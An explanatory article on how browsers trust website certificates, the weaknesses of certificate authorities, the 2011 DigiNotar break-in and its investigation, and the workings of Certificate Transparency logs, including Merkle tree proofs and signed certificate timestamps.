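# Certificate authority failures, Certificate Transparency, and public logs for AI model releases

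## How a browser decides to trust a website

A website certificate is a signed statement that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular website. Certificates are issued by certificate authorities (CAs), which may be companies, government bodies or non-profits. A browser accepts certificates from any CA on a list kept by the browser's maker, and almost every encrypted connection on the public web begins with the browser checking a certificate. The system dates from the 1990s, and for most of its history nobody outside a CA could see all the certificates that CA had issued. After a break-in at the Dutch CA DigiNotar in 2011, engineers began to record certificates in public logs, and others have since applied the method to software packages and AI models.

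### Hashes and signatures

The scheme needs two pieces of cryptography. The first is a cryptographic hash function, which takes a file of any length and computes a short string of fixed size, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces a hash of 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. Two people can therefore check whether they hold the same file by comparing their hashes.

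A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys, one private and one public. The signer hashes a document and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document, and nobody can make a matching signature without the private key. A valid signature shows only that someone who had the private key signed exactly these bytes. The document may still be false, and the signer may have stolen the key.

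### One connection to a bank

Suppose a customer types bank.example into a browser. The browser finds the server's network address, connects, and starts TLS, the protocol behind the "https" in web addresses. The server sends its certificate, which contains the name bank.example, the server's public key, the certificate's start and end dates, the name of the issuing CA, and that CA's signature over the rest.

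A CA seldom signs website certificates with its most valuable key, the root key. It keeps the root key offline and uses it to sign certificates for subordinate CAs (also known as intermediates), which sign the website certificates. The bank's server therefore sends the subordinate CA's certificate along with its own. The browser uses the subordinate's public key to verify the signature on the bank's certificate, then uses the root's public key to verify the signature on the subordinate's. The root certificate is already on the customer's device, in the root store, the list of CAs that the software trusts. No higher CA vouches for the root, so the browser trusts it only because it is on that list.

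*How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) reduces this "path validation" to two conditions: the name in the certificate matches the name the user wanted, and a trusted path leads from the certificate to a root. Browsers add further tests. According to Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) on its root store, Chrome checks that the dates are current, the keys and algorithms are strong enough, and the chain does not pass through a CA Google has blocked.

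A certificate is public, so an impostor could copy the bank's. The server therefore proves that it holds the matching private key by using it to sign a hash of the messages the two sides have just exchanged. The browser and server each compute a shared secret from random values in those messages, which an eavesdropper cannot do. They use this secret to encrypt everything that follows, including the login page that the customer sees.

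The browser verifies signatures and consults a list of trusted CAs, but it doesn't check which CA the bank hired. An attacker who has a certificate for bank.example from any CA on that list, along with the matching private key, will pass every test above. The attacker also has to get between the customer and the bank. *User Profiles* (2025), a paper on browser security, gives two requirements for such an attack: control of a trusted root and the ability to redirect the victim's traffic. Someone who runs a Wi-Fi hotspot can redirect traffic for a few dozen people, and a government with power over the national telephone company may be able to do so for millions.

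### What the CA checks before it signs

In domain validation, the basic check, a CA confirms only that the applicant controls the domain name. It typically gives the applicant a random value to place at an agreed address on the website or in the name's entry in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of names. If the CA finds the value there, it signs the certificate. Software can do all of this in seconds, with no human involved.

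The CA makes this check over the network, so an attacker who can divert the CA's traffic, even briefly, can pass as the owner. Since March 2025, the industry's common rulebook, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, has required CAs to confirm the result from several places on the internet, so a local diversion is no longer enough. Under the limits in force since March 2026, the check may be up to 200 days old when the CA issues a certificate, and the certificate may last another 200 days, so a browser can be relying on evidence that is 400 days old. In March 2029 the limits fall to 10 and 47 days, which reduces that maximum to 57 days.

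Before issuing an extended validation (EV) certificate, the CA also looks the company up in official registers and confirms that the applicant may act for it. The CA puts the company's registered name in the certificate, where a visitor who checks can see it. EV does not strengthen the encryption, and browsers do not require it. If a bank has an EV certificate and an attacker obtains an ordinary domain-validated one for the same domain, the browser accepts the attacker's certificate too.

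### Any CA can vouch for almost any name

The structural weakness of the system is that a bank's choice of CA doesn't stop browsers from accepting a certificate for its site from any other CA they trust. *Certificate Root Stores* (Purushothaman, Thompson and Abdou, 2021) compared the lists of trusted CAs kept by Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and Google and found large differences, including in which government-owned certificates they trust. A bank's customers are therefore exposed to different sets of CAs depending on their device, and the bank has no say in which CAs are included.

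Mozilla trusted 144 root certificates for websites in October 2025, according to *New Lists of Mozilla Root CAs* (Wilson, 2025). That figure is already out of date, because *March 2026 Mozilla News* (Wilson, 2026), a briefing to the CA/Browser Forum, listed 13 roots for complete removal and 11 more that would lose their trust for websites. *Upcoming April 2026 NSS Root Store Changes (Bug 2017317)* (Wilson, 2026) names most of them. These changes would leave about 120 roots, not counting any Mozilla has added since. Microsoft's store is the largest, with 346 roots, according to *Introducing the WebPKI Observatory*, a post on the practitioner's blog Unmitigated Risk about a public database of CA incidents.

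The number of roots is only a rough measure of how many organisations a user relies on. One CA often owns several roots, though Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) limits each owner to two from September 2027. But every root can also have many subordinate CAs beneath it, each with a key that can issue certificates.

The length of the list matters because the chance that at least one root will fail grows with the number of roots, even if each is very safe. To use invented numbers, if each of 120 roots had a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious failure in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999^120, or about 11 per cent.

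Small certificate authorities (CAs) can pose as much danger as large ones. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024), a measurement study, found that Let's Encrypt had issued 52 per cent of the certificates it collected and Google Trust Services another 16 per cent. But a root that signs a few hundred certificates a year for one country's ministries can usually vouch for bank.example just as effectively. The podcast Root Causes devoted an episode, *The Size of the CA Is Not the Size of the Risk*, to the misconception that bigger CAs are riskier. There are exceptions. Browsers restrict several CAs to certain domains, and software that copies the bare list of CAs loses those restrictions, as curl's *CA certificates extracted from Mozilla* warns.

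Browsers also rely on companies to which CAs delegate work. A CA can sign a certificate for a subordinate CA whose key another company holds, and browsers then accept that company's signatures as well. A CA can also rely on an outside firm to vet applicants before it signs their certificates. In 2017, the CA/Browser Forum barred outside firms from checking whether an applicant controls a domain, though they may still verify other details, such as a company's identity. Google holds a root's owner responsible for every subordinate CA and delegated party below it.

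Holding a root's owner responsible for the CAs beneath it assumes that the owner knows which CAs those are. In 2026 the Japanese CA SECOM filed an incident report on Mozilla Bugzilla, the public tracker where CAs report their mistakes. Two years earlier, SECOM had followed Chrome's approval procedure for subordinate CAs that an outside organisation would run directly beneath its root. It later signed a cross-certificate, in which one CA vouches for another's existing key, without realising that the same procedure applied. The other CA already had externally run subordinates, so the cross-certificate extended Chrome's trust to them as well.

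Site owners have had two partial defences. One is a CAA record in DNS, which names the CAs that may issue certificates for the domain. The CA/Browser Forum has required CAs to check this record since September 2017. Because the CA does the checking, the record stops an honest CA from making a mistake but not a dishonest CA or an intruder who has taken control of the CA's systems. The other defence is pinning, in which the browser carries a list of the keys it will accept for a site. Pinning binds every CA, but each change requires a new browser release. APNIC's *Whose certificate is it anyway?* (2023) found that only Google, Facebook, Yahoo and the Tor Project still had built-in pins in Chrome.

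### Controls before public logs

Root programs are the teams that decide which CAs a company's software trusts, and they have the power to remove a CA. Linux Foundation's *The View from Here* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla, Opera and Cisco among the companies with root programs. A root program can refuse an applicant, restrict a CA, or distrust it so that the software stops accepting its certificates. Google makes these decisions at its "sole discretion", and most copies of Chrome receive an updated list of trusted CAs within a day of its release. But a root program has to learn that something went wrong before it can respond, and three older controls were supposed to help with that.

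The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association of certificate authorities (CAs) and browser makers, adopted version 1.0 of the Baseline Requirements in November 2011, and it took effect in July 2012. The requirements cover how CAs must check applicants, what a certificate may contain and how long it may last. By their own terms, they are not mandatory until software makers adopt and enforce them, so they bind CAs only through the root programs. Changes can also take years. The Forum first voted to retire SHA-1, an ageing hash function, in October 2014, and the deadline for the last remaining uses in certificates and revocation lists was September 2026. The requirements also prohibit misissuance, which means issuing a certificate that breaks the rules, especially one that the owner of the domain name did not authorise, but the prohibition does not reveal when misissuance has happened.

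Auditors are meant to supply that knowledge. Root programs require regular audits, usually under WebTrust, which grew out of the North American accountancy profession, or under the European ETSI standards; PKI Consortium's *List of Trust Lists* records both. The auditor, whom the CA chooses and pays, examines the CA's procedures and a sample of its records, then reports on a past period. Audits do find problems. Of the 75 compliance incidents in Wilson's March 2026 briefing, 19 were labelled "audit finding", compared with 15 cases of misissued website or CA certificates. But auditors rely on the records the CA has, so their sample will not include a certificate that an intruder made and then erased from those records.

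CAs have a poor record of finding their own failures. In the database that Unmitigated Risk describes, which covers 1,690 incidents from 2014 to 2025, root programs found 52 per cent of the incidents, automated tools outside the CAs found 14 per cent, and the CAs themselves found 9 per cent. These shares deserve some caution because they leave a quarter of the incidents unexplained and the database holds only disclosed incidents, but the gap between root programs and CAs is wide enough to remain after substantial correction. Root programs are still trying to close it. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) announced a policy, in force since July 2026, meant to make CAs' operations easier for auditors and the public to understand.

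A CA can revoke a certificate, declaring it invalid before its end date, if, for example, someone has stolen the private key or the original check was faulty. For years, browsers learned about revocations in two ways. A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed file of the serial numbers that a CA has cancelled, which browsers can download. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser asks the CA's server about one certificate when it connects to a website, or the website fetches the signed answer itself and "staples" it to its own certificate.

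Neither works well. Google notes that some CRLs approach 100 megabytes, that OCSP queries reveal to a third party which sites a person visits, and that an attacker on the local network can block those queries. The last flaw is the worst, because browsers have generally accepted a certificate when no OCSP reply arrives. If they refused to connect, a slow CA server could make thousands of legitimate websites unreachable. An attacker who is already intercepting the victim's traffic can therefore get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the query. The Forum made OCSP optional in March 2024, and judging by the small sample of government sites in *Public Sector TLS Trends*, Let's Encrypt had abandoned it by May 2026. Chrome now relies on a compact list, compiled and distributed by Google, of revoked CA certificates and of website certificates that their CAs revoked for a few serious reasons.

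A CA must know about a certificate before it can revoke it, and a faster list would not change that. Many early OCSP servers returned "good" for any serial number that was not on the list of revoked certificates, including those of forged certificates the CA had no record of. In August 2012 the CA/Browser Forum voted to forbid that response for certificates the CA had never issued, and gave CAs a year to comply. The rule still depends on the CA's own records being complete.

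The bank is the only party with an obvious reason to object to a false certificate for bank.example, but it is also the party least likely to see it. The CA issues the certificate to the attacker, who presents it to the victims' browsers, which accept it without a warning. The problem is how anyone outside a CA can know what it has signed.

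## DigiNotar, 2011: a break-in nobody outside could see

In July 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA, issued at least 531 false certificates for names that included google.com, facebook.com and cia.gov. The first public report of a false certificate came seven weeks after the intruder began issuing them. By then DigiNotar had found many of them but had not told the public.

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of notaries. It issued ordinary website certificates, certificates for PKIoverheid (the Dutch government's certificate system), and "qualified" certificates, which people could use to sign documents with the same legal force as a handwritten signature. On 30 August 2011 it hired the Dutch security company Fox-IT to investigate. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011) gave the first findings six days later. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten,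 Prins and colleagues, 2012) gave Fox-IT's final account the following August, after the firm had copied disks from 265 of DigiNotar's systems.

### From a web server to the CA servers

The intruder (one person or several) got in on 17 June through two public web servers that ran an outdated version of DotNetNuke, a program for managing websites, with known security holes. The intruder placed small scripts on these servers to move files in and out of the network. One server held a file with the password to a database in DigiNotar's office network, and the firewall let that server connect to the database. Hoogstraaten and colleagues leave open whether the intruder got the password from this file. By that afternoon the intruder was running programs on the database server.

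The CA servers stood in a room protected by several doors, a hand scanner and a PIN code. Nobody could reach their part of the network directly from the internet, but other parts of DigiNotar's network could connect to it through a firewall with many exceptions in its rules. The intruder built tunnels from one machine to the next, sending remote-desktop traffic through the port normally used for encrypted web traffic, and reached the CA network on 1 July. They could then control the CA servers' desktops from outside the building. According to Prins, all the CA servers belonged to one Windows domain, so a single administrator password opened all of them, and it was weak enough to find by brute force.

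The intruder first tried to sign a certificate on 2 July and spent eight days experimenting with the CA software. At 13:05 on Sunday 10 July they succeeded with a certificate for *.google.com, where the asterisk stands for any name directly under google.com, such as mail.google.com. By midnight they had made 283 certificates. Two batches of 124 followed on 18 and 20 July, although DigiNotar told Fox-IT that the second batch was a copy of the first and that it had already taken steps to stop its release.

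DigiNotar discovered the breach on 19 July, after staff restored a broken automatic test that compared issued certificates with the office's records. The test found certificates that had no matching record. DigiNotar revoked 128 certificates immediately, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July. It also brought in an outside security firm, whose report listed two CA servers as compromised. By the end of July DigiNotar believed it had contained the incident. Fox-IT later concluded that the intruder had compromised all eight CA servers.

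Those revocations total 332, the number of false certificates that Fox-IT later recovered from DigiNotar's databases. DigiNotar's signing logs did not record the serial numbers needed for revocation, so staff could revoke only the certificates they could find in a database. The Google certificate that the attacker later used was not in the databases. Its serial number survived only in a deleted file, which Fox-IT recovered.

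### Why the key hardware did not help

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in hardware security modules. These devices store keys, make signatures on request and never release a key unencrypted. To activate a key, an authorised employee had to insert a smartcard and enter a PIN. While the key was active, the module signed whatever the CA software sent it without requiring the card and PIN again, whether an employee or an intruder was operating that software.

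DigiNotar left many keys active because it had automated the work that used them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that six of the eight servers were generating certificate revocation lists automatically, which they could do only with active keys. DigiNotar also required two people to approve each certificate request, but this check came before the request reached the CA server. The server then had the request signed automatically, so an intruder who controlled the server could skip the approval.

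The hardware should at least have prevented the intruder from copying the keys and continuing to sign elsewhere, and the last known false certificate dates from 20 July. But the false certificates already issued worked without further access to DigiNotar, and the one used against Google's users was valid until July 2013.

### Discovery through one browser's list of keys

From 4 August, somebody used that certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran on a large scale. The certificate passed the standard checks. DigiNotar's OCSP server had no record of the serial number but, like many such servers at the time, it returned "good" anyway, 654,313 times in total.

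On 28 August a user called "alibo" posted a screenshot on Google's Gmail help forum. It showed Chrome warning that Gmail's certificate was invalid. Claburn (2011), in *Gmail Attack Highlights Web Insecurity*, reported that the user claimed to live in Iran and suspected either the government or the internet provider ParsOnline.

Chrome showed an error because of pinning, the built-in list of acceptable keys described earlier. In May, ImperialViolet's *Public key pinning* (2011), a post by the Google engineer Adam Langley, had announced that Chrome would require a listed key in the certificate chain for most Google sites from version 13. The listed keys belonged to Verisign, Google's own CA, Equifax and GeoTrust, so a chain from DigiNotar failed, and users could not click past the error. Palmer (2011), in *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, described the effect as "Spoofing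 becomes DoS", meaning that the attacker could still block a Chrome user from reaching Gmail but could no longer impersonate it.

Luckily, the attacker chose Google, which made Chrome and could add pins for its own sites. Other site owners had to ask. In *Certificate Pinning via HSTS*, Palmer told them to "email us!" and admitted that this did not scale. The intruder had certificates for 46 domain names, and if the attacker had impersonated a site without pins, Chrome would have accepted the certificate, just as other browsers accepted the one for Google.

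Detection also depended on someone in Iran using a recent version of Chrome. In the comments below Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011), several readers complained that US export rules prevented Iranians from downloading or updating the browser. One wrote that many friends had recently run into the same problem with Google. If so, others had seen a warning before "alibo", who was the first person known to have posted it where Google would notice, 24 days after the mass interception began.

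The German government's computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August. Staff searched their management software for the certificate's serial number and did not find it. To revoke the false certificate, they had to create another one with the same serial number and revoke that.

### How many certificates and how many victims

Fox-IT identified 531 certificates by searching the signing logs for names that DigiNotar should not have certified. Of these, 344 carried domain names, including 25 for www.cia.gov, 22 for *.skype.com and 14 for *.torproject.org, the site of the Tor anonymity network. The other 187 carried names such as "VeriSign Root CA". None of the 333 certificates that Fox-IT recovered, including the one posted from Iran, had the attributes needed to sign further certificates as a CA. The investigators had only log entries for the remaining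 198.

This method would miss a false certificate with an ordinary name, such as that of a real Dutch customer. The investigators also found 236 serial numbers they could not match to any certificate. Some may belong to certificates already counted whose serial numbers were missing, and others may be the result of software errors. Prins had written in the interim report that there was no indication of further false certificates, but according to the final report, the list of 531 is not exhaustive and the true total cannot be verified.

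The estimate of victims comes from DigiNotar's OCSP server, which logged the internet address of each computer that checked the Google certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 different addresses and located 95 per cent of them in Iran. They use this percentage inconsistently. Elsewhere they apply it to requests, and they mention only about 6,000 addresses outside Iran, or 2 per cent of the total. Prins had put Iran's share of the addresses above 99 per cent. A sample of the foreign addresses consisted mainly of Tor exits and other relays, which people in Iran could have been using, so all these figures support the conclusion that the attack was aimed at Iran.

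The number of people is much less certain. A household or an office may share one address, and one person may use several in a month. Old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 did not make OCSP requests, so their users are missing from the count. Fox-IT could count victims from this log only because the attacker did not block the requests.

The log also did not record what the attacker took. Anyone who logged in to Gmail through the false server may have given away a password, or a login cookie that would open the mailbox without one. With access to someone's email, the attacker could also have reset that person's passwords on Facebook or Twitter. Fox-IT had no data from Google showing how often this happened.

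### What is known about the attacker

Technical evidence links the break-in to the later interception. The intruder usually reached DigiNotar through relay computers in other countries, but on 24 July a request arrived directly from a home broadband address in Iran. Five seconds later the same request came through one of the usual relays, as if someone had corrected a mistake. The Iranian address had already begun checking the status of a false certificate for Yahoo's login page less than two hours after the intruder made it. A neighbouring address, which had also used the intruder's scripts on the web server, made the first three status checks (OCSP requests) for the Google certificate.

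That is good evidence that the people who broke in, or close associates, were working from connections in Iran. It does not identify them, because a home computer can also serve as a relay. Hoogstraaten and colleagues infer from the victims' location that the intruders wanted to spy on Iranian internet users. They name no person or organisation, and they passed the addresses to the Dutch police.

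Many people suspected the Iranian government. In *DigiNotar Hacked by Black.Spook and Iranian Hackers*, a 30 August post on the blog of the security company F-Secure, Mikko (2011) pointed out that a government or a rogue internet provider could redirect a country's traffic. Fox-IT thought DNS cache poisoning more likely, though it did not consider this proven. In this method, an attacker floods a provider's DNS server with forged replies until it stores a false address for a site. The server then gives that address to its users until the entry expires. This would explain why the number of OCSP requests repeatedly rose and then collapsed, and why users of relays outside Iran had their traffic intercepted, since their computers would still have asked a local DNS server for Google's address. An attacker can poison a cache without controlling the network, so the scale of the interception is weaker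 evidence of government involvement than it first appears.

The intruder also claimed a connection with an earlier case. In March 2011 someone had broken into Comodo, another CA, and obtained false certificates. A message from that break-in contained the phrase "Janam Fadaye Rahbar", which Fox-IT translates as "I will sacrifice my soul for my leader". The same phrase appeared in a script on one of DigiNotar's CA servers, and the intruder also issued a certificate for *.JanamFadayeRahbar.com. By itself this is weak evidence, because the press had covered the Comodo message in March and anyone could have copied the phrase. Later, a person calling himself "ComodoHacker" published a program signed with the private key of the false Google certificate, which connects him to the DigiNotar break-in. The connection to Comodo still depends on the name and the phrase.

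### Why DigiNotar's logs could not clear it

Browser makers needed to know which of DigiNotar's many CAs they could still trust, and the investigators could not tell them. The software that logged each signature ran on the CA servers, where the intruder had full administrator rights. The signing logs listed more false certificates than the databases still contained, which was direct evidence of tampering. Two log files failed the CA software's integrity check, although a hurried shutdown during the response may explain at least one of these failures. On the server that issued government certificates, logging stopped at 02:13 on 2 July, presumably because the intruder switched it off, and did not resume for eight hours.

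Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that suspicious log entries might show that something had happened, but that their absence proved nothing. A competent intruder would leave a log of ordinary, correctly signed entries, just like an honest CA's.

The integrity check could not settle the matter either. All the log files on the government server passed it. In the interim report, Prins had contrasted this with the servers known to have issued false certificates, though he would not rule out misuse. The final report describes how an intruder might have got around the check by copying the database and logs, issuing certificates, and then putting the old copies back. The restored files would be genuine but would contain no record of the certificates issued in between.

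Some of DigiNotar's other records were more useful. The firewall's logs, stored on a separate machine, held more than 112 million entries for June and July, and Fox-IT used them to trace the intruder's route through the network. But a firewall records connections between machines, not what a CA signs. The hardware module also kept a log, but switching the module off erased it. Its manufacturer recommended sending the entries to a separate server, which DigiNotar had not done.

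Fox-IT cleared only the CA that issued certificates for card payments in shops, mainly because the smartcard for that CA's key had reportedly been in a vault throughout the break-in. Fox-IT had only DigiNotar's word for this, since DigiNotar had no records of when employees had used the smartcards.

Browser makers could not simply keep trusting the certificates issued before 17 June. Fox-IT thought the CA software might have been able to copy an existing certificate's serial number and dates, changing only the public key. A false certificate could then appear to be years old. The investigators concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected CAs, including those DigiNotar had issued properly.

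The same problem would arise at any CA that keeps its only signing records where an intruder can change them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues recommend a separate log server behind a one-way data connection. That would make it much harder for an outside intruder to alter old entries, but browser makers and site owners would still have to rely on the CA to read the log and report what it found. Certificate Transparency is designed to let them read such a record themselves.

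### Silence, removal and bankruptcy

DigiNotar had several chances to warn others before the mass interception began on 4 August. It found false certificates on 19 July and a message from the intruder the next day. On 28 July it learned that a computer in Iran had checked the status of one of the certificates. A warning on any of these dates would have given browser makers at least a week to block DigiNotar before the interception began.

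Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) describes permanently removing DigiNotar as a last resort. The first reason it lists is that DigiNotar had revoked certificates without telling Mozilla, including some for Mozilla's own Firefox add-ons site. The second is that nobody knew how far the breach went.

By 30 August, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft had all announced action against DigiNotar (Rashid, 2011). Mozilla at first exempted certificates that DigiNotar issued under the Dutch government's root. In a passage quoted on the software-hosting site Launchpad, Mozilla explained that the Dutch emergency team had considered those certificates safe and that the government had asked for the exemption. The government then audited DigiNotar and withdrew its assurance. On 3 September it announced that it no longer trusted the company and took over its management.

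Even after removing DigiNotar's root from its list, a browser could still accept a DigiNotar certificate if another trusted CA had cross-signed it. On 6 September Mozilla (2011) issued another update that explicitly blocked DigiNotar's root and several of its subordinate CAs. Microsoft later blocked cross-signed certificates too, according to Frantzen's *More DigiNotar intermediate certificates blocklisted at Microsoft*.

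The Dutch telecommunications regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of qualified signatures on 14 September, and a court in Haarlem declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the post on Google's forum.

The Dutch government needed longer to stop using DigiNotar's certificates, because they supported the system citizens used to prove their identity online, as well as the vehicle and property registers. The government and qualified certificates were revoked on 28 September, and most others on 1 November. Even after that, the tax administration kept using some of its certificates, having added other protections and accepted the remaining risk. Two of DigiNotar's machines were too important to tax and customs to shut down, and Fox-IT never examined them.

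## How Certificate Transparency works

On 22 November 2011, twelve weeks after the first public report of the false Google certificate, two Google engineers proposed a way for people outside a CA to see what it signs. *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011) aimed to make it "impossible (or at least very difficult)" for a CA to issue a certificate without the domain owner's knowledge. Every public certificate would go into a public log. Each website would send browsers evidence that its certificate was in the log, and browsers would refuse certificates without that evidence. Domain owners would check the log for certificates they had not ordered.

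A week later Langley explained the constraints behind the plan in *Certificate Transparency* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. The browser had to get everything it needed from the website itself, because firewalls, proxies and public Wi-Fi login pages often block connections to other servers. The scheme also had to become compulsory, since few site owners had adopted optional protections, even easy ones. Certificates expire, so browsers could phase it in by requiring evidence only for those issued after a certain date. The log would not show which certificates were genuine, because a large site may use several valid certificates at once and only its owner knows which ones it ordered.

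The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, released the first specification in June 2013 as RFC 6962, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013). *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), published as RFC 9162, formally replaces it. Both specifications are experimental. But browsers still implement the 2013 version, according to the security company Encryption Consulting.

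Engineers had other remedies available. Pinning had exposed the DigiNotar attack, and some proposals would have let any site announce its own pins, but a site that lost its key would be unreachable until the pin expired. The Perspectives and Convergence projects used "notaries", servers that scanned the web from several places and could tell a browser whether they had seen a certificate before. A notary can't distinguish a forged certificate from one the site has just installed, and the browser has to wait for its answer. With DANE, a site owner lists the correct certificate or CA in DNS, and DNSSEC protects the entry with signatures. This transfers trust from CAs to the companies that run and sell domain names. In *Certificate Transparency*, an article for the magazine acmqueue, Laurie considered their security record worse than that of CAs and reported that at least 4 per cent of browsers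 and other clients could not fetch DNSSEC records. Logs avoided these problems, and sites could adopt them gradually. However, Laurie was judging the alternatives by requirements written for Chrome, and Google could make Chrome enforce its own scheme, an advantage that the notaries and DANE lacked.

### A log with eight certificates

Certificate Transparency (CT) arranges log entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that reduces the whole log to one hash and lets people check parts of the log without downloading the rest. A single long file would be simpler, but everyone would have to download it repeatedly and compare copies to make sure nothing had changed, which would waste a lot of bandwidth and storage.

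If a log contains eight certificates, its software hashes each one to get h1 to h8. It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, so h1 and h2 give h12, and h3 and h4 give h34. It repeats this until one hash remains, called the root.

```
                      root
                 /            \
            h1234              h5678
           /     \            /     \
        h12       h34      h56       h78
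        / \       / \      / \       / \
      h1   h2   h3   h4  h5   h6   h7   h8
```

In RFC 6962 the hash function is SHA-256. With ‖ meaning that one string follows another, the rules are:

```
h1  = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ entry 1)
h12 = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ h1 ‖ h2)
```

Before hashing, the software puts a 0x00 byte in front of a log entry and a 0x01 byte in front of a pair of hashes. Without these bytes, someone could present the string h1 ‖ h2 as a single log entry. Its hash would be h12, so a shorter, false list of entries would produce the same root as the real one.

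The log operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. This signed statement is called a checkpoint, or a "signed tree head" in RFC 6962.

If the operator later replaces certificate 3 with a different one, h3 changes, which changes h34, then h1234, and finally the root. To keep the old root, the operator would have to find a different certificate with the same hash as certificate 3, which nobody knows how to do. Deleting a certificate or swapping two of them also changes the root. Anyone who saved the earlier checkpoint has the operator's signature on the old root and can show that the log no longer matches it.

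**An inclusion proof.** To prove that certificate 3 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The person checking hashes the certificate to get h3 and then makes three more calculations, where H(a, b) is the rule above for hashing a pair:

```
h34   = H(h3, h4)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)
root  = H(h1234, h5678)
```

If the result equals the root in the signed checkpoint, the certificate is in the log, and the checker has confirmed this without the other seven certificates. The checker also needs the certificate's position, which is third in this example, because the position determines which hash goes on the left at each step.

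Suppose the log held only the first four certificates yesterday, so yesterday's root was h1234. Someone who saved that root can use a **consistency proof** to check whether today's eight-entry log still begins with the same four certificates. The operator sends a single hash, h5678. The checker computes H(h1234, h5678) and compares the result with today's root. If the operator had altered any of the first four certificates, today's tree would have a different hash in place of h1234, and the result would not match today's root.

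The proof is this short because the old log fills exactly half of the new tree. Proving growth from three entries to eight takes four hashes: h3, h4, h12 and h5678. The checker combines h12 and h3 to rebuild the old root, then uses all four to build the new root.

A verifier checks both proofs by comparing hashes with a checkpoint, so neither proof can show whether the operator has signed a different checkpoint for somebody else. A later section describes the further measures needed to detect such a split view.

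The tree's advantage grows with the log, because each doubling of the number of entries adds only one hash to an inclusion proof. A log of about a billion (2^30) certificates needs inclusion proofs of about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. By the formula in RFC 6962, a consistency proof for the same log needs at most 31 hashes, or 992 bytes. A full copy of the log would take up about 1.5 terabytes if the average entry were 1,500 bytes.

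### From the application to the browser

When the bank from the first section applies for a certificate, its CA checks that the bank controls bank.example, as before. The CA then needs evidence from the logs to put inside the certificate. But the logs can only provide evidence about a certificate they have received, and if the CA added the evidence to a finished certificate, the contents would no longer match the CA's signature.

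The CA gets around this by signing a draft, called a precertificate, which has the same name, key and dates as the planned certificate, plus a "poison" field. Software must reject any certificate with a field of this type that it doesn't understand, so nobody can use the draft to run a website. RFC 6962 lets the CA sign the draft with its usual key or through a separate certificate made for the purpose. In a ballot at the CA/Browser Forum (2025), two members of Chrome's root program proposed ending the use of separate certificates from March 2026, because these certificates added complexity and gave attackers another target.

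Signing a precertificate commits the CA, so Laurie and colleagues count signing one for the wrong applicant as misissuance of the certificate itself. A CA therefore can't excuse a false precertificate in a log by saying that it never issued the final certificate.

The CA sends the precertificate to several logs, along with the certificates that connect it to a root. Each log publishes a list of the roots it accepts and rejects any submission that doesn't lead to one of them. This keeps out junk and identifies the CA responsible for each entry. The log must store the whole chain, so that a CA can't avoid blame by submitting an incomplete one.

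The log does not check whether the bank asked for the certificate, so it records forgeries from accepted CAs as well as genuine certificates. The design depends on this, because the bank can only find forgeries that are in the log.

In return, each log sends a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). The SCT contains the log's ID, the time to the millisecond, and a signature over that time and the contents of the planned certificate. The CA removes the poison field, inserts the SCTs, and signs the final certificate. The bank installs this certificate without changing its server software.

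A server can also send SCTs separately while it sets up the encrypted connection. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* allows no other alternative to embedding them, because Chrome stopped accepting SCTs in stapled OCSP responses with version 148. Most servers don't support this method, so site owners usually rely on their CA to embed the SCTs.

When a customer visits bank.example, the browser makes the usual checks on the certificate and then checks the SCTs. It removes them from the certificate to reconstruct what each log signed, and verifies each signature with the log's public key. The browser already has a list of these keys from its maker, so it doesn't need to delay the page by contacting the logs.

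Meanwhile, the logs add the precertificate to their trees and sign new checkpoints. Monitors download the new entries. If the bank watches the logs, or pays a company to watch them, it will find the certificate and recognise it. If it finds a certificate it did not order, it can ask the CA to revoke that certificate and can report the CA to the root programs. RFC 6962 leaves this response to "existing business mechanisms", and revocation has the weaknesses described earlier.

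### Why an SCT is only a promise

A signed certificate timestamp (SCT) is a log's signed promise to add a certificate within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay. It does not prove that the certificate is already in the log.

According to Laurie, Google first wanted to put an inclusion proof in every certificate. A log needs copies in several locations so that one failure doesn't stop CAs from issuing certificates. All the copies have to agree on the order of the entries before the operator can compute a new root. Agreement would usually be quick, but a network or server failure could delay it for hours or even days. CAs would not accept that delay when issuing certificates.

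The log can almost immediately send the CA a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a signed promise to add the certificate to the log. Before sending it, the log has to store the certificate safely, probably in more than one data centre, but it can decide the certificate's position in the log later.

The merge delay is a compromise between giving log operators time to recover from faults and letting monitors see certificates soon, since a dishonest operator could use the whole delay to hide a false certificate. When Laurie wrote, Google was considering delays from several hours to a couple of days. Encryption Consulting gives the limit for RFC 6962 logs as 24 hours. If a log meets that limit, an attacker can use a logged certificate for at most 24 hours before monitors can see it.

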